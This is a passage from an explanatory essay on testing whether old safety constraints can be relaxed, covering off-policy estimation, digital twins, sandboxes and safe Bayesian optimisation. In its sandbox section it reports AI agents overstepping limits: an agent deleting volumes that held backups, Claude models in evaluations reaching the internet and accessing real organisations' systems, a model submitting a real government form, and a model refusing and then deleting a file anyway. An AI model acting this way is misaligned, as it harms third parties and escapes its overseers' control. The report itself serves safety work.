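A clear reading also doesn't stay valid indefinitely. At SLAC, any change to the lockout cancels the earlier verification, and electricians retest after a pause in the work. A similar rule for the ramp would cancel the reading whenever somebody moved a machine or changed the robot's wheels.

Inspecting a hazard usually exposes the inspector to some risk. SLAC notes that electricians testing for voltage usually have to enter the zone where an electric arc could burn them, and it requires protective equipment there. Someone testing a ramp with a friction meter may also slip. But these risks are smaller than the one the constraint forbids, and the inspector can prepare for them.

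### Reusing the old policy's records

When no convenient instrument can measure a hazard, the operators may still have thousands of records of what happened under the old policy, and can sometimes use them to estimate how a different policy would have done. This technique, called importance weighting, gives a record more weight if the new policy would choose the recorded action more often than the old one did, and less weight if it would choose it less often.

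Suppose, for this example only, that the rule on the ramp is looser. The old policy climbs at 0.5 m/s on 90% of trips and at 0.7 m/s on the other 10%. In 1,000 trips, the wheels slip on 9 of the 900 slower climbs and 4 of the 100 faster ones. A proposed new policy would choose each speed half the time.

The weight of each trip is the new policy's probability of choosing that speed divided by the old policy's. This is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a climb at the lower speed and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for one at the higher speed. The 9 slips at the lower speed therefore count as 5, and the 4 at the higher speed count as 20. That makes 25 slips in 1,000 trips, or 2.5%, compared with 1.3% under the old policy. The new rate is halfway between the slip rates at the two speeds (1% and 4%) because the new policy chooses each speed half the time.

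*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the general formula:

$$\hat{R}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the old policy and $\pi$ is the new one. Record $i$ contains the situation $x_i$, the action taken $a_i$, and the result $r_i$, which is 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise.

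The formula is right on average only if the old policy had some chance of taking each action that the new one might take. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or full support. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) explains that without overlap, the error depends on the expected result of the actions missing from the data. When the result measures harm, leaving those actions out makes the new policy look less harmful than it is.

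Suppose the old policy always climbs slowly and never skids, while the new one would climb at 1.5 m/s on 30% of trips and skid on 5% of those climbs. The new policy's true skid rate is 1.5%. The data from the old policy contain only slow climbs without skids, so the estimated rate is zero, and another 10,000 slow climbs wouldn't change it.

The weights average 1 when the data fully overlap with the new policy, so a lower average is a warning. In this example, every recorded climb has a weight of 0.7, and the missing 0.3 is the share of the new policy's trips for which the data provide no evidence. A cautious operator who assumes the worst about that share can conclude only that the skid rate is between 0 and 30%. This range is correct but too wide to justify lifting the limit.

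Overlap can also be too small to be useful. When a run consists of several actions, their weights multiply. If the old policy takes the forbidden action 1% of the time and the new one always takes it, the weight is 100 after one step and 10,000 after two. Only about one run in 10,000 takes the action twice in a row, and that run has to represent all the others. A sample of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such run, and the estimated harm from the second step is then zero.

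### Dejavu

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses importance weighting to decide whether a new policy may replace one that already works safely. The method, Dejavu, trains the candidate policy in a simulator, then tests it using only recorded runs of the current policy in the real environment, so the candidate doesn't act there until it has passed. If the simulator is poor, fewer candidates pass and the tests take longer, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy.

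For each recorded run, Dejavu calculates a weighted cost:

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,\min(\rho_{0:t},\,\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, and $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the weights up to step $t$. Dejavu caps this product at $\rho_{\max}$ so that no single run can dominate the result.

The average of $X$ estimates the candidate's real cost, but the test needs an upper bound on that cost. Dejavu gets one from an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, run after run, that the average is below some value $m$:

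$$K_n(m)=K_{n-1}(m)\,\big(1+\lambda_n(m)\,(m-Y_n)\big)$$

$K_n$ is the gambler's capital after $n$ runs, $Y_n$ is the weighted cost of run $n$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_n$ is the stake, chosen before the run. The capital grows when $Y_n$ is below $m$ and shrinks when it is above. If the true average is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, growth in the capital from 1 to 20 is strong evidence that the average is below $m$. The upper bound $U$ is the highest $m$ for which the capital has not yet reached $1/\alpha$.

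Dejavu replaces the current policy with the candidate if $U$ plus an allowance for costs after step $H$ is no higher than the cost limit. Operators can check this after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes, because the guarantee covers the whole series of bets. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because repeated checks give operators more chances to stop at a lucky result.

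The test requires a lot of data. With the settings Tangri and Calliess used on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, their formulas imply that a candidate needs about 430 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test, even if it has no weighted cost in any run.

Each test may also pass an unsafe candidate by mistake, and a fixed risk per test would add up as it does with repeated fast climbs. Tangri and Calliess instead divide a fixed total risk among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test may use half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never exceed the total. Dejavu also reuses the data from a refused candidate when testing the next one. When a test promotes a candidate, Dejavu passes that test's share of the risk to later tests, which is legitimate because promoting a safe candidate is not an error. In the experiments, the total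 was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The theorem then gives at most a 10% chance that Dejavu ever deploys an unsafe policy.

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods on HalfCheetah, on a navigation task with 16 hazard regions, and on a small grid with icy tiles. The "real" environments were also simulations, whose settings made the training simulator too optimistic. Each method had 20 training runs per task.

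| Method | How it chooses new policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Learns directly in the real environment | Highest reward, but often over the cost limit |
| SPiDR | Trains cautiously in simulation and deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| HCPI | Tests candidates with an older statistical bound | Safe, but hardly improved |
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation and tests on the old policy's runs | Safe, with the most reward among the safe methods |

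SPiDR also needed its level of caution tuned for each real environment, while Dejavu did not.

### Where the missing data show up

When the cap on the weights applies, it lowers the estimated cost, which makes the candidate look safer. Tangri and Calliess measure this problem by the average weight after capping, which they call the retained mass. It is 1 if the cap never applies, and the further it falls below 1, the more of the candidate's behaviour the estimate undercounts.

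Tangri and Calliess's guarantee assumes that the cap never applies, yet the mean retained mass was 0.80 on HalfCheetah, 0.92 on the navigation task and 0.98 on the icy grid. If it were 0.80 at every step of a HalfCheetah run, and every undercounted step incurred the full cost, the hidden cost could be as high as 20, against a limit of 5. They also ran the deployed policies in the simulated "real" environments and measured their costs. These measurements are better evidence of Dejavu's safety on HalfCheetah than the theorem, whose assumption did not hold there. Taking such measurements on a ramp that might still be oily would mean crossing the constraint.

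Some well-known methods cap each step's weight at 1 before multiplying the weights together. The harm they estimate for a new policy can then never exceed the old policy's harm, so even a dangerous candidate would look at least as safe as the policy it replaces. Dejavu caps only the product, so high and low weights can offset each other first.

Tangri and Calliess did not design Dejavu to find obsolete constraints. That use is inferred from their method, and it would require a cost for harm itself, such as a slip on the ramp, whereas the cost in HalfCheetah is for exceeding a speed limit.

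The larger difficulty is overlap. Dejavu's cap in the experiments was about 2.7. If the old policy takes the forbidden action 1% of the time and the candidate always takes it, the retained mass after one step is 1% of 2.7, or 0.027. The estimate then includes less than 3% of that step's cost, so a low estimate is almost no evidence that the true cost is low. If the old policy never takes the action, the retained mass and the estimated cost are both zero, and the candidate would pass. Read literally, the paper's assumption about the cap doesn't rule this case out, although Tangri and Calliess state that it does. The assumption concerns only weights in recorded runs, and an action the old policy never takes has no weight there. Anyone using the method on an old constraint should therefore check the retained mass before the estimated cost.

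This limits how far statistics can get round premise 2. Importance weighting can reduce the need for further crossings by reusing data from past ones, but the robot has obeyed the rule for forty weeks and so has no crossings to reweight. The method is more useful for small changes to the policy. During training, Dejavu penalises candidates that stray far from the current policy, which keeps the weights close to 1 and the retained mass high.

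Old records can also mislead if the hazard has changed since. Tangri and Calliess assume that the real environment doesn't change, and leave changing environments to future work. If a machine began to drip oil last week, records from before the leak make a faster policy look safer than it now is. Dejavu starts a fresh set of data after each promotion but keeps the old set after a refusal, so operators who learned of a change would have to discard the earlier runs themselves.

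## Simulation and digital twins

The warehouse has no recent fast climbs to reanalyse, but its operators can simulate a robot climbing the ramp at 1.5 m/s as often as they like, without damage if it skids. What they learn about the real ramp depends on how the simulation's builders chose the floor's friction.

### Simulators, twins and sandboxes

A simulator is a program that uses a model of an environment to calculate what would follow from an action. The model may be generic, such as a model of a robot of a certain make on any smooth slope. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real system, updated with data from that system. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the US National Academies in which information also flows from the twin back to the real system. A simulation of the ramp would count as a twin if the robot's sensors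 kept updating it and the operators used its predictions to set the robot's speed.

*Beyond Training* (2026) defines a software sandbox as an isolated place where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Unlike a simulator, which calculates what a command would do, a sandbox runs the real command. The agent's clean-up command, for example, deletes copies of the records. The result can mislead if the copy differs from the original. A simulator has the same weakness, and its model of how the system works can also be wrong.

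### What a simulated crossing establishes

Suppose the oily patch lies on a bend in the ramp with a radius of 0.5 metres. If we ignore the slope, the wheels hold the bend as long as the coefficient of friction $\mu$, which measures how well they grip the floor, satisfies

$$\mu\ \ge\ \frac{v^{2}}{g\,r}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $r$ the radius and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The robot needs a coefficient of about 0.46 at 1.5 m/s but only 0.05 at 0.5 m/s. Suppose also that this floor has a coefficient of 0.7 when dry and 0.2 under oil.

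At 1.5 m/s, the simulated robot holds the bend on a dry floor and skids on an oily one. This shows what would happen if the model were right about the oil, but no number of simulation runs can show whether the real floor is dry.

Simulation alone is sometimes enough. If the warehouse had since widened the bend to a radius of 2 metres, the robot would need a friction coefficient of only 0.11 to take it at 1.5 m/s. It would not slip even on oil, so the operators could raise the limit without checking whether the oil was gone. But when the answer depends on whether the hazard is there, that information has to come from outside the simulation.

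### How a twin goes stale

A twin receives fresh data all the time, which seems to solve this problem. For an old constraint it often doesn't, for the following reason:

1. The builders fit the twin to recent data from the real system.
2. The robot has obeyed its limit, so those data contain no fast climbs.
3. The data therefore can't correct any quantity that matters only in a fast climb, and it keeps the value the builders first gave it.
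4. A simulated fast climb therefore returns the builders' old assumption.

Fitting a twin means choosing the settings $\theta$ that make its predictions match the measurements as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues write this as

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\,y_i-\hat{y}(x_i,\theta)\,\big\|^{2}$$

where $y_i$ is a measurement and $\hat{y}(x_i,\theta)$ is the twin's prediction for the same conditions $x_i$. On the ramp, the friction coefficient is one of the settings. With a coefficient of 0.7, the twin predicts that the robot holds the bend at 0.5 m/s, as it did on all 10,000 climbs. With a coefficient of 0.2, it predicts exactly the same. The sum of errors is equal for every value above 0.05, so the fit can't tell a dry floor from an oily one.

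If the builders made the twin just after the accident and entered 0.2, it will still predict a skid in week 40, whether or not the oil is still there. Operators might take this as new evidence for the rule, when it only repeats the accident report. If the builders took 0.7 from the flooring manufacturer's catalogue, the twin will predict a safe climb even with oil on the floor. That error is more dangerous because it encourages the operators to lift the limit. Either twin could predict travel times and battery use on slow climbs very accurately, so its accuracy on what the operators can check doesn't show whether it is right about the fast climb.

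Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this problem in data centres, where records of routine operation cover few of the possible states and actions. They argue that a twin's predictions improve as data accumulate, which narrows the gap between a policy's simulated and real performance. But their bound on that gap depends on the model's largest error over all states and actions. Recording more slow climbs does not reduce the error for a fast climb, so the largest error may never shrink. They also recommend building physical laws into the twin. This helps because the formula for the bend holds at any speed and can be used without causing a skid to learn it, but physical laws don't determine how much oil is on the floor.

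A twin can avoid the problem if something the robot does within the limit also depends on the oil. Suppose the wheels slip very slightly even at 0.5 m/s, and slip more on oil. Data from a sensor precise enough to record the slip would fit some coefficients better than others.

The builders can also measure the forbidden region by other means, such as video. In *TwinRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a block, using 30 human demonstrations from one part of its workspace. The arm failed every attempt in a second part. When they added 30 demonstrations generated in a digital twin of the second part, it succeeded in 62.5% of attempts there. The arm had no real demonstrations from that part, but the builders knew its layout because they had made the twin from smartphone video of the scene. Xu and colleagues caution that real trials are still needed to account for physical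 dynamics. A video of the ramp would show where the bend is but might not reveal a thin film of oil.

### Simulating many possible ramps

When nobody knows the friction coefficient, the operators can simulate many values. Roboticists call this domain randomisation, and they commonly train policies to do well on average across the simulated versions. A good average can hide a serious hazard. Suppose 97 of 100 simulated ramps are dry and three are oily, and the robot skids only on the oily ones. The average skid rate is 3%, below a 5% limit, but the robot will skid every time if the real ramp is oily.

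*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), one of the methods in the comparison with Dejavu, adds a penalty for uncertainty. It starts from a bound, which in simplified form is

$$C_{\text{real}}\ \le\ C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{sim}}$ are a policy's total costs in reality and in simulation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $D$ is the average distance between the simulated and real outcomes of a single step, and $L$ measures how strongly future costs depend on the state the robot ends up in. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so a small error per step can become a large error in the total cost.

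Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real system. As and colleagues therefore replace it with something they can calculate, which is how much the simulated versions disagree. At every step, SPiDR asks $n$ versions to predict the next state and adds their variance to the cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\big)$$

Here, $s_{i,j}$ is version $i$'s prediction for component $j$ of the state, such as the robot's sideways position, and $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. At 0.5 m/s, every version of the ramp predicts the same path, so the penalty is zero. At 1.5 m/s, half of them might predict that the robot stays on its line and half that it drifts 2 centimetres outwards in one step, which gives a variance of 1 square centimetre. The penalty applies at each step of the bend.

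As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then ran each one on real machines, with five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR's policies stayed within the safety limit on both. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. On the Go1, SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, a competing cautious method run with its default settings, followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The trials are few, but they are evidence from real hardware that the penalty works.

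However, SPiDR would do little to remove an old constraint. The SPiDR paper (As et al.) acknowledges that its agent may avoid high-reward regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. A dry ramp with an unknown friction coefficient is such a region, so the robot would keep climbing it slowly.

The penalty also doesn't detect a mistake that all the versions share. If the builders simulate only coefficients between 0.6 and 0.8, every version predicts a safe climb and the penalty stays near zero, even if the real floor is oily. The safety theorem excludes this case by assuming that the gap between simulation and reality has a bound that the penalty covers. When As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a simulated race car whose training simulator left out some relevant effects, it was the only method that met the limit. So agreement among the versions isn't always misleading, but operators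 should make sure that at least some versions include the hazard.

### Finding the measurement that would settle the question

A digital twin that can't determine whether the oil is there can still show what to measure. The operators list what they don't know, vary each item over its plausible range, and see which ones change the outcome. On the ramp, the unknowns might be the robot's load, the exact radius of the bend and the friction coefficient. The load doesn't affect the outcome in the formula, because the grip the robot needs and the grip it has both increase in proportion to its weight. The operators can measure the radius with a tape measure. They also need to measure the friction coefficient, because it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 and the outcome changes at 0.46.

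The operators now know from the simulation what to measure, where to measure it, what reading is good enough and how precise the instrument has to be. If a friction meter is accurate to within 0.05, any reading above 0.51 means the wheels should hold, provided the meter grips the floor as the wheels do. If the reading were 0.48, the operators would need a better instrument or a lower speed. When several unknowns act together, the operators have to vary them in combination in the simulation, because a worn wheel and a thin film of oil might each be harmless alone but not together.

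Xu and colleagues use a twin similarly, to choose which real trials to run. TwinRL runs many attempts in the twin, looks for object positions where the robot arm tends to fail but can still learn something, and has people guide the real arm through those cases. Across four tasks, the arm reached nearly 100% success with about 20 minutes of practice on the real robot, at least 30% less than earlier methods needed. Practising likely failures is reasonable when the arm may drop a block, but on the ramp those cases would be the ones most likely to end in a skid, so the operators should measure the floor there before they try driving on it.

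### What two recent twins showed on real equipment

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) used a digital twin to collect failures that would have been dangerous to collect on a real robot arm. The arm had learned from human demonstrations to pick a particular candy out of a cluttered area and to put an object in a bowl. They built the twin from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. In the twin, they moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, turned them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the arm's movements. They collected about 500 runs per task, and about 40% of the runs failed.

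They used these runs to train a score that warns of failure:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$$

The quantity $h$ scores a single moment by how well the camera sees the object, how familiar the object looks and how good the grip would be. Taking the minimum makes $Q$ depend on the worst moment still to come. With a sum, several good moments could make up for a failed grasp. When $Q$ falls below zero, TAIL-Safe adjusts the planned movement up to ten times to raise $Q$, and halts the arm if it can't.

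Ahmed and Begum then ran 50 trials per condition on the real arm. The arm succeeded in every trial of both tasks with TAIL-Safe, compared with reported success rates of 25% and 20% without it. A quarter of 50 isn't a whole number, so the 25% rate, the trial count, or both must be inexact. The result covers only disturbances no larger than those in the twin, and Ahmed and Begum show that the method becomes unreliable with larger ones.

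They also compared the twin's predictions with results from the real arm. The twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed. It uses the arm's camera to track objects' positions but doesn't model contact or friction, so its optimistic errors occurred at the moment of contact. A simulation of the ramp could be wrong in the same way, because the ramp's friction is what is in doubt.

Zhang and colleagues describe DCVerse, a system that uses a digital twin to check control policies for a data centre's cooling before anyone uses them on the plant. The twin simulates each proposed action, DCVerse replaces any that would break a limit with the nearest allowed one, and an engineer can review the result. The air entering the computers must stay between 18 and 27 °C, with a relative humidity between 30% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues note that the fear of outages often makes operators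 conservative, so cooling plants are a natural place to look for outdated precautions.

In the twin, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than the standard rules and never broke a limit. The paper's abstract describes this as validation on a real-world cooling system, but Zhang and colleagues checked only the twin's calibration against the real plant. The twin's average error was between 0.5% and 2.9% for six quantities, including water temperature and power use.

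These small errors are evidence of the twin's accuracy only under the conditions in the plant's records. The best policy ran the fans more slowly and kept the chilled water colder than the standard rules did. If the records come from routine operation, they may contain few hours with those settings, and the twin's accuracy at those settings is unknown. A data centre considering the policy could look for such hours in its records and calculate the twin's error for those hours alone.

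### Rehearsing a software command

Software agents have an advantage over the robot because they often don't need a separate model. Some tools offer a dry run, in which the program lists what it would do without doing it. A dry run of the clean-up command would show which records it was going to delete, and the agent could check whether any were live. A dry run reads the current storage, so it doesn't go out of date as a twin does, although the storage could still change before the real run. It also leaves out any effects its programmers didn't include. At PocketOS, a dry run might have listed one volume for deletion without showing that the backups were on it.

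A language model can also judge the agent's plan before any tool runs. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), one such framework had 83% recall, meaning it missed about one in six dangers. A model that sees only the plan also cannot determine how the storage is laid out.

Engineers can also run the command in a sandboxed copy of the system, which can reveal more than reading the command. *Lumen-bench* (2026) took tool calls that language models had already made and replayed them on a representative copy to see what changed. In one of its examples, a call looks harmful but does nothing, because it filters job candidates by a field that no record contains. Conversely, a model could write a careful refusal and then delete a file anyway. The replays did not take place in a real organisation, so their results depend on how representative the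 copy was.

For the clean-up command, the copy has to reproduce the storage layout as well as the records. If the engineers put copied archives and copied live records on separate volumes for tidiness, they remove the hazard from the copy. The command will then delete only archives and look safe in the test, even if the real system still keeps both on the same volume. A copy also leaves out whatever the engineers can't duplicate, such as payment services or other companies' systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends imitating such outside services and sealing off the sandbox's files, network and passwords. *LPS-Bench* (2026) replaces the tools with stand-ins that have no connection to live systems, which prevents real side effects but tests the stand-ins' behaviour rather than the tools'.

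The fastest method is to have a language model imitate the tools. In ToolEmu, GPT-4 generates the response that each tool would give, for 311 tools in 36 toolkits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* reports that an evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in real sandboxes, and that human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be real risks. ToolEmu can show that an agent tends to delete things without checking, but not whether this company's archive still shares storage with its live records, because the language model invents the storage. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) used a version that deliberately invents situations in which the agent is more likely to fail, which is a good way to test the agent's caution but doesn't show whether an old hazard is gone.

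### Checking that the sandbox is sealed

These rehearsals are harmless only if they are isolated from the real system. The PocketOS agent wrongly assumed that its command was isolated.

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic found the same kind of mistake in its own tests of hacking skills. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests had left the access open. Neither company knew this, and nobody had verified that the tests were isolated. Three models were involved, and only one stopped after concluding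 that its target was real. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

Later reviews found more cases. In September, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the number of tests known to have reached the open internet had risen to four, all built by the same outside partner. In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents on live websites outside its hacking tests. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considers the real-world effects of the October cases minimal. It has restricted live internet access across its internal tests until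 it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

Suppliers divide responsibility for the isolation differently, so it is easy to misunderstand. *Beyond Training* compares four large AI vendors and finds that OpenAI offers its own isolated environment, while Anthropic's tool for controlling a computer requires customers to build theirs. Before rehearsing the clean-up command, the engineers should therefore send the live database a harmless, read-only request from inside the sandbox. The request should fail. They should also check that the same request succeeds from a machine that has access, because a mistyped address would make it fail from anywhere.

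## Small steps from known safe ground

Testers can break the rule by a little, measure how close the harm is, and use the reading to decide how far to go next. For example, driving up the ramp at 0.6 m/s breaks the robot's 0.5 m/s limit, but a slip at that speed may do no damage. If the wheels slip more than they should, the testers can stop there. This approach contradicts premise 3, that crossing a constraint exposes someone or something to the harm.

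Most careful people would do something like this without being told. The research adds a way to calculate how large the next step may be and how much to trust a reading as it ages.

### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a system's best setting by trying only settings it can certify as safe. One application was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where some patterns help the patient recover and others are painful.

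SafeOpt begins with a safe set, which must contain at least one setting that really is safe. On the ramp, this would be 0.5 m/s. Each trial returns a noisy reading of how safe the setting was. SafeOpt fits these readings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results at untried settings by assuming that similar settings give similar results. For each setting $x$, the model gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is larger for settings far from any that SafeOpt has tried. These form the confidence interval $\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$. A larger $\beta$ makes the interval wider and the algorithm more cautious.

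The lower end of the interval, $\ell_t(x)$, is the worst safety at $x$ that the evidence still allows. SafeOpt also needs a limit $L$ on how much safety can change between neighbouring settings, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. A new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies

$$\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two settings and $h$ is the safety threshold. In other words, SafeOpt takes the worst plausible safety at $x$, lets it fall as fast as $L$ allows all the way to $x'$, and checks that it is still above the threshold.

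SafeOpt chooses among the settings that might be the best and those where a good reading would enlarge the safe set. It tries the one with the widest confidence interval. After 10,000 climbs at 0.5 m/s, another would barely narrow the interval, so SafeOpt would choose a higher speed from within the safe set.

If SafeOpt's assumptions hold, the chance that it ever tries an unsafe setting is at most $\delta$, which the user chooses in advance. This limit covers the whole series of trials, so the risk doesn't build up as it does when a company repeats a test with a fixed chance of an accident.

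### What time does to old readings

SafeOpt assumes that safety never changes, which is the wrong assumption for an old constraint. Its confidence intervals only get narrower, and its safe set only grows. A speed that passed in week 1 would still count as safe in week 40, even if a machine had since begun to drip oil on the ramp. SafeOpt would also give a reading from the day of the skid the same weight as one from this morning.

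Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, adapted the method to changing conditions. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process in which two readings inform each other less the further apart they are in time. The user must also supply a limit $L(t)$ on how much the safety of any setting can change between one time step and the next. At each step, TVSafeOpt updates the confidence interval $C_k(x)$ as follows:

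$$C_k(x)=\big(C_{k-1}(x)\oplus[-L(t-1),\,L(t-1)]\big)\cap Q_k(x)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the old interval grows by $L(t-1)$ at both ends. $Q_k(x)$ is the interval that the Gaussian process gives now, and $\cap$ keeps only the part that the two have in common. A new setting $x'$ then has to pass a stricter test than in SafeOpt, with the threshold set at zero:

$$\ell_k(x)-L_x\,d(x,x')-L(t)\ \ge\ 0$$

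Here $L_x$ is the limit on change between neighbouring settings, which was $L$ in SafeOpt.

As an interval widens, its lower end falls, so a setting certified as safe eventually loses that status unless someone takes a new reading. Its upper end rises, so a setting that was once clearly dangerous becomes possibly safe. But TVSafeOpt admits a setting only if the lower end of its interval is high enough, and waiting never raises the lower end. The passage of time can therefore be a reason to re-examine an old hazard, but it isn't enough to justify trying the setting.

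The safe set can also become empty, either because no setting is safe any longer or because the evidence is too old to certify one, and TVSafeOpt then stops.

### Testing the ramp

Suppose the robot has a sensor that measures wheel slip, and its software turns the readings into a safety margin. The margin is zero at the point where the robot would lose its line, positive when it has grip to spare and negative in a skid. The log from the accident puts the margin at 1.5 m/s at −0.4. The operators are confident that it changes by no more than 0.02 a week at any speed, and that it falls by no more than 1 for each extra metre per second. (These figures are invented, and they are separate from those for the bend in the ramp.)

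After 20 weeks, the margin at 1.5 m/s could have risen to zero, so a fast climb might be safe. After 40 weeks, it could be anywhere from −1.2 to 0.4. By then the accident is no longer proof that 1.5 m/s is dangerous, but the worst case is worse than it was on the day of the skid.

The operators have fresh readings at 0.5 m/s, and these give a lower bound of 0.5. They subtract 0.02 for whatever may change before the next test, which leaves 0.48. Since the margin falls by at most 1 per m/s, the robot may go up to 0.48 m/s faster, or 0.98 m/s. The operators then test one new speed a week, with enough climbs at each to narrow the interval. If the ramp is dry, the tests might go like this:

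| Speed tested (m/s) | Lower bound on the margin | Fastest speed permitted next (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.36 |
| 1.36 | 0.30 | 1.64 |

After two intermediate speeds, the robot may climb at 1.5 m/s.

If the oil is still there, the lower bound at 0.98 m/s might be only 0.05. Subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.03, so the fastest permitted speed is 1.01 m/s and the test effectively ends there. The robot hasn't skidded, and the operators have learned that the old limit was stricter than necessary. At 0.98 m/s, the robot climbs the 15-metre ramp in about 15 seconds instead of 30, but the operators may prefer not to run it every day with so little margin.

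The new permission to climb at 1.5 m/s is temporary. If the robot went back to climbing slowly after the test at 1.36 m/s, the lower bound there would fall from 0.30 to 0.14 in eight weeks. Going from 1.36 to 1.5 m/s uses up all of that 0.14 and leaves nothing for the following week's change, so 1.5 m/s would no longer be permitted. The robot can keep the permission by climbing at 1.5 m/s every day.

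All of this depends on the slip sensor. If the robot could report only whether it had skidded, a climb at 0.98 m/s would give the same report, "no skid", on a dry ramp and on an oily one. The operators would then move on to 1.36 m/s in both cases, and the robot might be wrecked on the oily ramp. Small steps therefore need a measurable warning sign that appears early enough to stop before the harm occurs. The slip must show up at least one step before the skid, and somebody has to read the result before the robot takes the next step.

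### What TVSafeOpt gains and gives up

Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt on an artificial problem in which the safe region is a disc that moves away and returns every 50 time steps. Both algorithms started from the same point, which is outside the disc for part of each cycle. At the three moments the paper illustrates, every point TVSafeOpt judged safe was inside the disc, while SafeOpt also judged some unsafe points safe. SafeOpt kept treating the starting point as safe after the disc had moved off it. TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret, the total reward lost by not making the best choice at each step, was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's.

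The second test was a simulated station with three gas compressors, which had to meet a changing demand with as little power as possible while staying within their operating limits. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret was 74.9% higher. Li and colleagues explain that conditions changed considerably from one step to the next, so the algorithm prioritized safety.

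A reduction of 73.9% still leaves some violations. By the paper's theorem, the safe set should, with high probability, contain no unsafe settings, so the experiment probably didn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The lost 40% also matters to someone rechecking an old constraint, because the settings that TVSafeOpt leaves out may include the one that has become safe.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when their current patients differ from those in their records. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adapts SafeOpt to choosing treatments, with the standard of care as the fallback, and considers sudden and gradual changes separately. In the version for sudden change, if current patients may differ from past ones, the algorithm observes new data for a fixed period and then reweights the old records before it chooses a treatment. The ramp's operators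 could copy this by taking new readings at 0.5 m/s for a week before trying anything faster.

### A way back that will still be safe

SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt treat trials as separate, so one choice doesn't restrict the next. But a moving agent can reach a safe place and then have no safe way out. For example, a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole may drive across lit ground to a lit spot, and then the ground behind it may fall into shadow.

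Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, proposed an algorithm for this situation, ST-SafeMDP. The method they built on lets an agent enter a place only if it can return to ground that was safe one step earlier. That is enough when nothing changes. When safety changes, the ground also has to be safe when the agent gets back to it. Wachi and colleagues therefore put a place in the agent's current safe set only if it meets three conditions:

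1. The lower bound on the place's safety is high enough now.
2. The agent can get there in one move from the previous step's safe set.
3. From there, one more move can take the agent into the next step's safe set.

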